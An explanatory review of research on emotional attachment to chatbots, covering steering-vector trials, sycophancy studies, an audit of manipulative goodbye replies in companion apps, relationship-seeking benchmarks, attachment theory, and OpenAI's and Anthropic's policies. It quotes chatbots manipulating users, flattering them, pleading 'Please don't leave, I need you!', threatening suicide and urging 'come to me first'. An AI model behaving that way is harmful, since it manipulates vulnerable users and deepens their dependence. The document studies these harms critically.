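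Users' attachment should therefore affect how a company retires a model more than whether it does. When the model is merely old or expensive to run, its users have a strong claim to several months' notice and a copy of their conversations. When it is dangerous, for example because it encourages delusions, a long notice period prolongs the danger to the users who are most likely to trust it. Character.AI had good reason to stop open-ended chat for under-18s after a 14-year-old user's suicide, even though some users called the ban "absolute hell". In such cases the company should act quickly, tell users why it is cutting them off, and put them in touch with someone they can talk to that day.

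## Which chatbot behaviours deepen dependence?

How attached people become to a chatbot depends partly on how it behaves, so companies could prevent some of the grief over retired models long before retiring them. The best evidence is a randomised trial in which people were sadder to lose a chatbot that acted like a friend than one that was cold and formal, though the difference was modest. Other experiments have found that flattery makes people more willing to return to a chatbot, and that pleas to stay keep them talking after they say goodbye. None of these experiments tested whether relying on a chatbot had narrowed people's lives, so none measured dependence in the full sense.

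### Making one chatbot friendlier or colder

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to different altered versions of a single model, so the results don't depend on which chatbot people would have chosen.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. The model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. This changes a layer's activations from h to h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual.

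To find the right vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, with only one reply in each pair being relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking reply invites a personal bond, for example by claiming feelings, describing personal experiences or confiding in the user. The researchers then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the other replies more likely. At λ = 1 the model was effusive, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal.

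Instructing a model to be friendly is easier than steering it, but users can undo an instruction by asking for something else. When simulated users tried this, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial had 2,028 participants, whose ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds matched those of UK adults. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a type of conversation (personal topics or debates about British policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Every Friday, participants rated their relationship with the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the two friendlier settings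 with the two colder ones.

| Measure | What participants rated | Increase with the friendlier settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Separation distress** | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 points |
| **Perceived understanding** | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.34 points |
| **Reliance** | Wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions, and using its advice | 2.71 points |
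| **Self-disclosure** | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.47 points |

Each of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance, but none is large. They also come from a comparison with deliberately cold chatbots, so making an ordinary assistant a little friendlier would probably change people's feelings less.

Separation distress, a sign of attachment, peaked at about λ = 0.5 rather than in the friendliest version. So did people's enjoyment of the chatbot and their wish for future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues suggest that lavish emotion and claims to have a life story put people off because people don't expect them from a machine.

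A company that keeps adjusting its chatbot to please people will tend to settle near the level of relationship-seeking that makes them most attached. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of λ = 0.28, more than halfway from the unaltered Llama to the setting at which attachment peaked.

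One part of the trial relied on behaviour instead of ratings. At the end, participants learned that the researchers would shut the chatbot down, and they could either say goodbye or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so they weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points against 36). But participants were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the other settings. Some may have been hoping for a kinder reply.

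### Missing a chatbot that people like less

The friendlier versions became less appealing over the four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions, but after the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen a little and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People also felt less understood each week, especially by the friendly versions. Yet their sadness when the week's conversations ended grew by about two points a week, and slightly faster with the friendly versions.

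Kirk and colleagues explain this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A long-time smoker may hardly enjoy cigarettes and still crave one after dinner. If repeated use of a chatbot strengthens the wanting while the enjoyment fades, people could miss it even after it has begun to bore them.

Attachment theory offers a different explanation. People often take an attachment figure for granted until they are about to lose them, and participants' sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. But routine could have the same effect. Someone who listens to a radio programme every morning may find it dull by the end of the series and still be sorry when it finishes. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants an equally friendly chatbot with a different name for the final week and seeing whether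 they missed it just as much.

Averages can hide differences between people, so the researchers also looked at each person's ratings over time. They found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less and less but were increasingly sad to stop, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. For every 11 people who discussed personal topics with a friendly chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

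"Dependency" is too strong a word for liking a chatbot less while becoming sadder to lose it. The researchers classified people by whether each rating rose or fell, so in principle tiny changes in both would be enough to count as dependency. Someone who is slightly bored with a chatbot and slightly sad to lose it may still have all their friends and make their own decisions.

After four weeks, the friendlier chatbots had made no measurable difference to people's depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection compared with the colder versions. People's mood was slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier ones, but this advantage also shrank over the month. If a friendly manner makes people sadder to lose a chatbot without making them happier while they have it, they gain little in return for the risk.

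The fading appeal of friendliness may help explain why companies make friendly models. They often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, when friendliness appeals most. If they asked the same people again a month later, they would have less reason to train for friendliness.

### Personal topics and memory

What people talked about affected their reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. In the same trial, people who discussed personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy. This was about three times the effect of friendliness, and the gap widened over the month. Part of the gap comes from the measure itself, because one question was whether people had used the AI's information or advice that week, and a debate about rail fares gives people less advice to use than a conversation about their marriage. People who discussed personal topics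 also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. This fits the French trial, where personal conversations with AI made people a little lonelier.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar effect on whom people prefer to confide in. After sharing an emotional experience with an AI for five minutes, 70% of people said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. In data from the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, preferences shifted toward AI and away from people only when the conversations were personal. This suggests that a chatbot's manner deserves the most care in personal conversations. Companies can hardly forbid personal topics, and many people benefit from having somewhere to raise them.

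Memory had little effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but those whose chatbots did were no more attached on most measures. Users of companion chatbots often believe that memory does deepen attachment. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study of 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI, one woman said her companion's recall of small details made her feel it genuinely cared.

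She may have been right about her own case, since her relationship had lasted for months and the trial lasted only four weeks. But users may also attribute closeness to memory when it comes from the chatbot's manner. Even among participants whose chatbots had no memory, the friendlier versions seemed to remember more.

### Flattery and claims of feeling

The steering vector changed several behaviours at once, so the trial can't show which of them made people attached. One candidate is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. Raising λ from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the model's score on a sycophancy test from 37% to 89%. Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, though, because it kept rising with λ while attachment peaked at a moderate setting.

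Other experiments varied flattery directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that flattering replies about a conflict made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also trusted the flattering AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. This doesn't establish the dependence claimed in the title, because people can plan to reuse a service without depending on it.

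*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people and comes closer to measuring dependence. In one study, participants received advice over a longer period from a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or received no AI advice. If flattery makes talking to friends feel harder, people have a reason to avoid their friends regardless of how much they love the chatbot. To establish dependence, researchers would still need to show that people then saw less of those friends.

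Chatbots that claim to have feelings plausibly cause attachment too, because an attachment figure has to seem alive. After a month with a friendlier chatbot, participants in the steering trial rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed, and 5 points higher on whether it really was conscious and could feel. But no group had a chatbot that was warm and attentive without ever claiming feelings, so nobody yet knows how much of the attachment depends on those claims.

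### Pleas at the moment of leaving

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying something like "I think I'll log off now." Two people classified 200 replies from each app.

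In an audit of six companion apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to users saying goodbye used at least one manipulative tactic in five of the apps. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to improve users' wellbeing, never used these tactics, so a companion can let people leave without manipulating them. The audit cannot show whether the other companies intended their chatbots to discourage people from leaving. On Character.AI, for instance, users write many of the characters, including some jealous lovers.

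The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral or a manipulative reply, and the person could then leave or stay for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Reply used in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
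| **None** | "Goodbye and take care." (start of the reply) | | 16 seconds |
| **Suggesting it is too soon to leave** | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| **Seeming hurt or needy** | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| **Demanding an answer** | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" (start of the reply) | 20% | 55 seconds |
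| **Hinting at something the user will miss** | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| **Refusing to let the user go** | Jessie grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| **Ignoring the goodbye** | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |

(Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic.)

The paper's headline finding that these tactics increase engagement up to 14 times is based on the number of messages. The most effective tactic increased the time people stayed about sixfold, to less than a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. Three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

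These tactics can work without an existing bond. In a further experiment, the hint about "one more thing" was as effective after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. The researchers did not test whether the tactics create a bond. The tactics may hold people's attention without creating attachment, as a television cliffhanger does.

People resented some of the tactics more than others. In a final experiment, participants who read the needy reply or the one about grabbing an arm were much more inclined to stop using such an app than those who read a neutral reply. The hint about "one more thing" did not have this effect. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the cruder tactics, but not the hint, which kept people in the conversation longest.

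### Leaving someone who seems hurt

Someone who has used a companion for a year may react differently to a needy message than someone who met Jessie 15 minutes ago. De Freitas bases his explanation on the caregiving system, which makes people comfort someone who seems distressed.

Suppose Leo, the student who turned to a chatbot after his breakup, says good night, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without him. If he leaves, he gives up a source of comfort and also feels he is abandoning someone who needs him. De Freitas calls this a "double whammy". He thinks older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after may be especially vulnerable, as may adolescents, who are sensitive to others' feelings before they can fully control their impulses.

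The young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed describe something very similar. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He ended up asking what was worrying it. His companion ran on ChatGPT, so this behaviour also occurs outside companion apps.

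In the worst case, a Character.AI companion that had become possessive threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to leave it. The threat frightened her even though she knew the companion was not a real person. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role as much as from anything the company intended.

These accounts show that some users feel responsible for a chatbot, but they come from 16 people, recruited partly because they had posted about their relationships online. The experiment with Jessie does not support the theory, because the needy reply kept people chatting for less time than any other tactic and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. De Freitas can reasonably answer that nobody feels guilty about leaving a stranger, so his theory needs a test on people who are attached to the chatbot.

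Nobody has yet tested his prediction that users who feel responsible for a chatbot will withdraw more from other people. Researchers would have to measure users' guilt first and then follow their friendships for several months. He also predicts that attachment makes needy messages more powerful, which is also untested. If researchers increase users' attachment to a companion chatbot, for example through repeated conversations, a plea to stay should keep those users in the chat longer.

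A trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues could test this at little extra cost. After four weeks, the researchers would give half the participants a neutral goodbye and half a needy one, then explain why afterwards. If the theory is right, the needy goodbye should affect people who had the moderately friendly chatbot more than people who had a cold one. If it affects both groups equally, politeness is a better explanation.

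### Testing models for relationship-seeking

Trials of this kind take months, so researchers have also built benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models reply. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) developed one, *INTIMA*, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They identified 31 kinds of behaviour in Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 messages in which a user behaves in these ways. Another model then classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or doing neither.

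All four models tested, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did so the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude-4 was the most likely to resist a user who treated it as a partner, but it set few boundaries with users who described depression or loneliness.

Kaffee and colleagues find it worrying that chatbots' boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Their scoring may overstate the problem, because it can count agreeing with a user's feelings or asking a follow-up question as reinforcing companionship, though a good friend does both. It would be more worrying if a model comforted a depressed user every night and never mentioned anyone else who could help.

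Tests that use single messages also miss how a conversation develops. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, applied INTIMA and two other benchmarks to longer conversations. They found that models can answer equally personal messages differently depending on how much the user has already confided, and that the difference can last for several turns after the user returns to small talk. For several behaviours, the models differed from human supporters most consistently when users pulled back from confiding.

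*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in conversations of up to 12 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. The user grew steadily more attached or dependent in some conversations but not in others. A judge scored each reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the bond.

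Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok. Both Claude models scored below 0.3, OpenAI's two about 0.4, Google's two about 0.8, and xAI's two between 0.8 and 1. One Google model told Ray that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective". When a user was becoming dependent, a Grok model replied, "Yes, come to me first". Large and small models from the same company behaved similarly, which suggests how a company trains its models matters more than their size.

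The main judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, made by the same company as the two lowest scorers, so its scores may be biased. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order, which makes the ranking fairly trustworthy. The size of the differences is less certain, because the highest score was seven times the lowest with the first judge but only 2.4 times with the second. In 10 of 24 planned comparisons, the two judges' scores also led to different conclusions about whether a user's growing attachment or dependence made a model's replies significantly more reinforcing.

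Neither benchmark measures how the replies affect people. Based on the steering trial, a model with a moderate score could create more attachment than one with a very high score, and a very cold model could leave some people feeling hurt. To learn how scores relate to effects on users, researchers would have to give people models with different scores for a month, then compare how many miss the model and how many stop calling their friends.

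## What kind of support makes people more autonomous?

Research on couples suggests that people tend to act more independently when their partner comforts them reliably and otherwise doesn't interfere. Making a chatbot colder may therefore not be the best way to keep users independent, even if a friendly manner makes them more attached. But it is much less certain that a chatbot can have the same effect as a partner.

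### The dependency paradox

In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), Brooke Feeney, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that people whose partners accept their need for support would need less of it and manage better on their own. Accepting a need means, for example, noticing that a partner is upset and responding kindly. She tested this prediction in two studies that combined questionnaires, observations of couples in the laboratory, an experiment and a six-month follow-up.

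*The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post about relationship research, describes an experiment with couples. One partner rated how far they accepted the other's dependence, using statements such as "I am responsive to my partner's needs". The other worked on difficult puzzles in a separate room and received instant messages from an experimenter posing as their partner. The messages contained hints, advice and sometimes whole solutions. People with more accepting partners solved more puzzles by themselves and were more likely to reject the hints.

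Feeney and Collins (2019) report in *The importance of relational support for attachment and exploration needs* that participants whose partners had been available to them while they discussed a personal goal were more likely to have achieved it six months later. These participants also became more independent over that time.

Attachment theory's explanation is that people who are sure of a partner's support don't have to spend time checking that they still have it.

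Feeney controlled the messages in the puzzle experiment, but she could not randomly assign people to accepting partners. It is easy to accept the needs of someone who rarely asks for anything, so people's independence may have made their partners more accepting. The follow-up makes this less likely, because it recorded how people changed after the discussion. Rejecting a hint also may not show autonomy, since avoidant people turn down help too. People with accepting partners solved more puzzles, which is better evidence.

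### The three parts of a secure base

Bowlby compared a secure base to a military base from which an expedition sets out and to which it can retreat. He wrote that "much of the time the role of the base is a waiting one", in a passage that Feeney and Collins quote in an earlier paper. In 2010, Feeney and Roxanne Thrush divided the role into three parts: being available, encouraging exploration, and not interfering.

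Suppose Ruth, the widow who talked to ChatGPT at night, wants to do her own tax return, which her husband always did. Her daughter makes herself available by telling Ruth to ring if she gets stuck. She encourages Ruth by telling her she'll manage, and avoids interfering by leaving the laptop alone, even though she could finish the form in ten minutes.

Feeney and Thrush observed married couples while one spouse worked on an unfamiliar task. According to Feeney and Collins's summary of the results, people with more supportive spouses were more enthusiastic, persisted longer and performed better, and their mood and self-esteem improved. When a spouse took over or gave unneeded advice, the person doing the task performed poorly and their self-esteem fell. Some spouses may have stepped in because their partners were already struggling, so the interference may not have caused all of the poor performance.

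Avoidant spouses tended to be less available, while anxious ones interfered more and encouraged less. A spouse can therefore fail as a secure base by being unavailable or by interfering.

Feeney and Collins think even a good base can be too passive. They say a supportive partner helps people notice opportunities, prepare for them and celebrate when things go well. They also say nobody should have to get all this from one person, and that people do best with a network of friends, relatives and mentors.

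### Autonomy and independence

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, leads to similar advice. It holds that people's motivation and wellbeing depend on three basic needs. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) defines them as autonomy (experiencing one's actions as freely chosen), competence (feeling capable), and relatedness (in education, belonging and having good relationships).

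People can rely on others and still be autonomous in this sense. A woman who asks her brother about a mortgage is acting autonomously if she wants his opinion and makes up her own mind. Someone who refuses all help because he expects people to let him down may have less choice than she does.

*Autonomy support and diastolic blood pressure* describes autonomy support as encouraging people to express and pursue their own choices and values, with little pressure. Closeness also seems to help. *With or Without You?* reports that people feel less autonomous when they are with others, unless they are close to those people.

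But people can feel autonomous without becoming more capable. If a chatbot praises every plan Leo makes, he may feel free and competent while his plans get worse. Feeney's studies are useful here because they also recorded what people did, such as how many puzzles they solved by themselves.

### When help backfires

Even welcome help can reduce effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?* describes two experiments. In the first, people who thought about how a partner helped them get fitter planned to put in less effort over the coming week than a comparison group. In the second, 74 students could play with a puzzle before starting a task meant to improve their university work. Those who had thought about how a partner helped them with academic work put the task off for longer.

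This seems to contradict the dependency paradox. Both could be true if people save effort when they expect someone to do part of the work, but become bolder when they expect comfort if the work goes badly. Ruth's daughter, for example, can offer to be on the phone without offering to fill in the form. This explanation needs testing because the same partner usually provides both kinds of help.

The distinction is especially important for assistants, whose main purpose is to do part of the user's work. An assistant that writes Leo's difficult email to his landlord saves him an unpleasant hour but gives him no practice at writing one. That works well if he only wants the email sent, but less well if he keeps avoiding such situations because he thinks he can't handle them.

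Emotional support can also backfire. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* tracked people's moods from day to day. Among those with strongly dependent attitudes, emotional support from a partner predicted a more depressed mood the next day, even after controlling for the previous day's mood and recent stress. Support had no clear effect among people with less dependent attitudes. Perhaps being comforted reminds some people that they couldn't cope alone. If so, the people who most want comfort from a chatbot may sometimes feel worse after receiving it.

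### Why coldness is not the answer

Feeney and Collins describe two ways poor support can leave people worse off. They may become overdependent, clinging to someone because they are unsure of that person or because that person keeps giving help they don't need. Or they may become underdependent, relying defensively on themselves because others have rejected them. A chatbot that turned cold could therefore make Leo seek reassurance more urgently, while an avoidant user might stop asking anyone for help, and neither would become more autonomous.

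The evidence that coldness increases anxious seeking is weaker than this theory suggests. In an experiment that Feeney and Collins describe, researchers made people's romantic partners seem either attentive or inattentive in a frightening virtual world. People whose partners seemed inattentive were more anxious than the others, but after this one episode of neglect, they stayed further from their partners in the next task.

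Clinging may take longer to develop and depend on comfort being unpredictable. Davis and Granqvist trace the anxious pattern to experiences with people who were only sometimes responsive. A chatbot that is affectionate on Monday and answers with a scripted refusal on Tuesday would resemble such a person more than a chatbot that was always reserved.

In the month-long steering trial, people were less sad to lose the colder chatbots, so a company can probably limit attachment by making a chatbot reserved from the beginning. But the participants had no earlier bond with the chatbot, so the trial can't show what happens when a familiar one becomes distant. Namvarpour and colleagues found that several teenagers were frustrated when Character.AI's stricter filters made conversations feel impersonal. Their frustration gives little reason to think they became more independent, though it doesn't show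 that they sought the chatbot more either.

### Why comfort is not enough

Reassurance can calm an anxious person for the evening without making them less anxious in general. Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues (2014), in *Filling the Void*, followed 134 committed couples who answered questionnaires three times, a year apart. They compared trust in a partner with the feeling that the partner encouraged one's personal goals. Both went with greater security, but each had its own link with anxiety or avoidance, and these links switched over time:

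| | Linked to lower attachment anxiety | Linked to lower attachment avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| **At the same time** | Trust in the partner | Encouragement of one's goals |
| **A year later** | Encouragement of one's goals | Trust in the partner |

Arriaga and colleagues think that anxious people mainly lack confidence in themselves, which encouragement can give them but reassurance can't. Avoidant people mainly lack confidence in others, and they become more secure as they learn they can rely on someone.

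*Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 326 newlyweds, support for personal goals predicted a fall in attachment anxiety over a year only if people also felt that their partners reassured them and responded to their needs. Telling Leo to be brave is unlikely to help much if he thinks nobody will be there when things go wrong.

Both studies measured how people saw their partners, and neither experimentally varied how encouraging those partners were. The 2014 study also lost 50 of its original 187 couples, and those who dropped out tended to have been together for less time. Still, the results suggest that the usual choice between a warm chatbot and a cold one leaves out the most useful kind of support, which is encouragement to do something outside the conversation.

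### What a human partner has that a chatbot lacks

Ruth's daughter has a job, goes to bed at eleven and loses patience if Ruth rings four times about the same form. She disagrees with Ruth about selling the house and asks why Ruth hasn't seen her friends lately. This is sometimes annoying, but it gives Ruth reasons to try things herself, consider someone else's needs and see other people again.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users don't have to worry about an AI companion becoming "annoyed or judgmental" because they talk to it so often. That could be a great relief to someone who fears being a burden. Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues (2017), in *Revising working models across time*, point out that human partners eventually grow weary of managing another person's insecurity, and an anxious person may take this weariness as proof of being unlovable. But an anxious person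 can also ask a chatbot the same question fifty times without anything external making them stop.

The chatbot's maker may also profit when Leo comes back. According to Feeney and Collins, anxious people sometimes help their partners partly to win their love or make them dependent, and people with selfish motives tend to give help that is unresponsive or excessive. A company that adjusts its chatbot to increase use can produce the same kind of help without any such feelings. More use is also good for Leo while he needs someone to talk to, but not when he would be better off at a friend's house.

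Shared interests seem to help people feel secure. *Fostering Attachment Security* found that couples who were repeatedly in situations where their interests matched became more secure with each other over time. But situations where both partners depended on each other seemed to make people more anxious. A chatbot that doesn't need its user might therefore be easier on an anxious person than a needy partner would be, as long as it doesn't pretend to need them.

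Someone can be paid and still be a good base. Therapists charge for their time, and patients may come to depend on them, a possibility that *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* examines in the treatment of depression. But therapists normally see patients by appointment, owe them professional duties and expect treatment to end, while most chatbots have no equivalent of a final session.

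### The case that a chatbot can be a partial base

A chatbot could be useful without being someone's only base. If people do best with several sources of support, it could be one of them, for example by helping Leo prepare for a party while his friends provide the rest of his support. Its role could also be temporary. A student might use it heavily during her first month at university and hardly at all by the spring.

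Much of what a secure base does is say encouraging things and avoid interfering. A chatbot usually waits until someone writes to it, and a company can train it to encourage people and leave decisions to them. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) turned autonomy support into specific chatbot behaviours, including offering options, letting people go at their own pace and avoiding words such as "must" and "should". That chatbot guided couples in confiding in each other, so it supported their relationship instead of acting as a confidant itself.

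People who expect little support may gain the most from being offered it. Feeney and Collins describe an experiment in which an offer of support improved these people's performance on a difficult task but made no difference to people who already felt well supported. If the offer matters more than who makes it, a chatbot might help someone with few friends more than someone who already feels well supported.

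In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), some users said that chatbots helped them learn ways of coping, put difficult feelings into words and think about their beliefs. But the study concluded that chatbots also limit the conditions under which people exercise autonomy. A user can choose which moral question to explore with a chatbot, but the company that built it has influenced which answers seem reasonable.

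Tests of the models themselves give limited evidence about what makes people more autonomous. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) had four models advise seven simulated people. A fifth model, GPT-5.4, rated DeepSeek-V3.2 highest on support for autonomy and relatedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 highest on support for competence. But autonomy is something a person experiences, and no people took part. The scores can show that models differ in manner, but a real user might find the highest-scoring model tiresome or act no more independently after talking to it.

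### The case that it cannot

The main objection is that a chatbot's encouragement may be worth very little. When an old friend tells Leo to apply for a job, he has reason to trust her advice because she has seen him at work and has talked him out of other ideas. A chatbot that encourages nearly everyone gives him no such evidence about himself. If encouragement reduces anxiety by making people more confident, it may stop working once they notice that they would have received it anyway. This objection would be weaker if the chatbot sometimes disagreed and gave good reasons.

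Another objection is that avoidant people become more secure by finding that they can depend on others, and confiding in a chatbot involves little of the risk this requires, as one avoidant student in Lin and Hou's interviews suspected. A chatbot might therefore help anxious people more than avoidant ones.

Studies in education hint at the same limit. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* notes that students whose schools use AI report more autonomy and competence, but much smaller gains in relatedness. Those studies measured how connected students felt to their teachers and classmates, so AI seems to have made students feel more capable without bringing them much closer to other people.

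A secure base also has to be available when something the person tries goes wrong. A chatbot can't give physical help, and the company may have replaced it by the time Ruth needs it. These limits matter more for a commitment that lasts years than for a single difficult phone call.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a position between the two. It accepts that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but calls the case of AI companions "more ambiguous" because they may also create emotional dependence. That seems right. A chatbot could plausibly be a base from which someone takes on a limited challenge, especially if they have other people to return to. There is much less reason to think it could be someone's only base without narrowing their life.

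### What would decide between them

Feeney's methods would work well for studying chatbots. Researchers could recruit long-standing users, separate users of companion apps from users of assistants, and ask each person to name a goal they want to reach through their own efforts. For six months, a third would keep their usual chatbot, a third would use a version that gave more reassurance, and a third would use a version that gave the same extra reassurance but also encouraged their goals and left them to do what they could themselves. This design would not require making anyone's usual chatbot less warm.

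At the end, everyone would work on one set of difficult puzzles while the chatbot offered hints, then on another set without it. The researchers would also check who had reached their goals and whom they had turned to on their worst recent day. If a chatbot can be a secure base, the people with the encouraging version should reject more hints, do better on the puzzles alone, reach more goals and turn to other people at least as often as before. If they reached no more goals than the others and saw less of their friends, the chatbot's encouragement would look like a pleasant substitute for taking action.

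The researchers would need to start with about 240 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, if people dropped out at the same rate as in Arriaga and colleagues' study of couples. They should also add a fourth group that has weekly phone calls with a human mentor, because a chatbot could help people become more independent and still be a poor replacement for someone who knows them.

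## What do developers and laws now require?

A chatbot that comforts people, encourages them and leaves their decisions to them could help some users take on a challenge alone. OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published rules, ask their assistants to behave roughly this way. US state laws require less for chatbots that talk to adults, mainly that companies disclose that the chatbot is AI and respond to signs of suicide risk. Most state rules about emotional dependence protect only minors, so a user like Leo, who is 20, must rely largely on what companies choose to do.

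### What OpenAI asks of ChatGPT

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) added a section called "Respect real-world ties". Under this section, the assistant should support users' connections to the wider world, even when those users see it as a companion. It must not take part in a relationship that undermines someone's ability or desire to have relationships with people, or escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative, for example by flirting.

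The section includes examples of good and bad replies. If a user confesses romantic feelings, the assistant can warmly say these feelings are fine as long as the user isn't withdrawing from real life, but can't say "you mean the world to me". If a user feels lonely, it can offer to talk but can't say it wishes it could hold them. If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, it should help them work out what has changed instead of answering yes.

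OpenAI therefore forbids the assistant from encouraging dependence but does not forbid users from becoming attached. This is sensible, because attachment need not narrow a person's life. The rule would also forbid some behaviour that users have described. For example, one man's ChatGPT companion asked him whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

The rule is harder to apply to a relationship that develops over months, and OpenAI's examples are all single exchanges. Suppose Leo talks to ChatGPT every night and never mentions that he has stopped seeing his friends. Each reply could resemble the good examples while the relationship as a whole does what the section forbids. The assistant would have to ask about his friends or spot a pattern across many conversations to notice the problem.

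The section has "root" authority, the highest level in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that nobody can override root rules in any conversation. A business that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model therefore can't legitimately instruct it to tell users they need nobody else. But the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and a model may not always follow it.

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by OpenAI staff, explains why ChatGPT's default personality should be warm without seeking emotional bonds. Giving ChatGPT a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death would "invite unhealthy dependence and confusion", a claim that is plausible but untested.

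OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers. It first published principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) and extended them the following August. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These rules apply automatically when users give an age from 13 to 17 or OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

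In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says that it designs ChatGPT to benefit users, not to maximise revenue or time spent using it that does them no good. One small example is a March 2026 update that made a model use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the hint about "one more thing" that kept people talking longest in the experiment on goodbyes. OpenAI presented the update as an improvement in tone, but it also removed a reason to stay in the conversation.

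### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on Claude is fine. That changes if the person wants to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. Claude can give emotional support, but it should also show concern for whether the person has other good sources of support.

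This test closely matches the idea of autonomy in self-determination theory, but it is hard for a chatbot to know what a user would endorse. A month after his breakup, Leo might sincerely say he would rather talk to Claude than to anyone else, and a year later wish he had gone to more parties.

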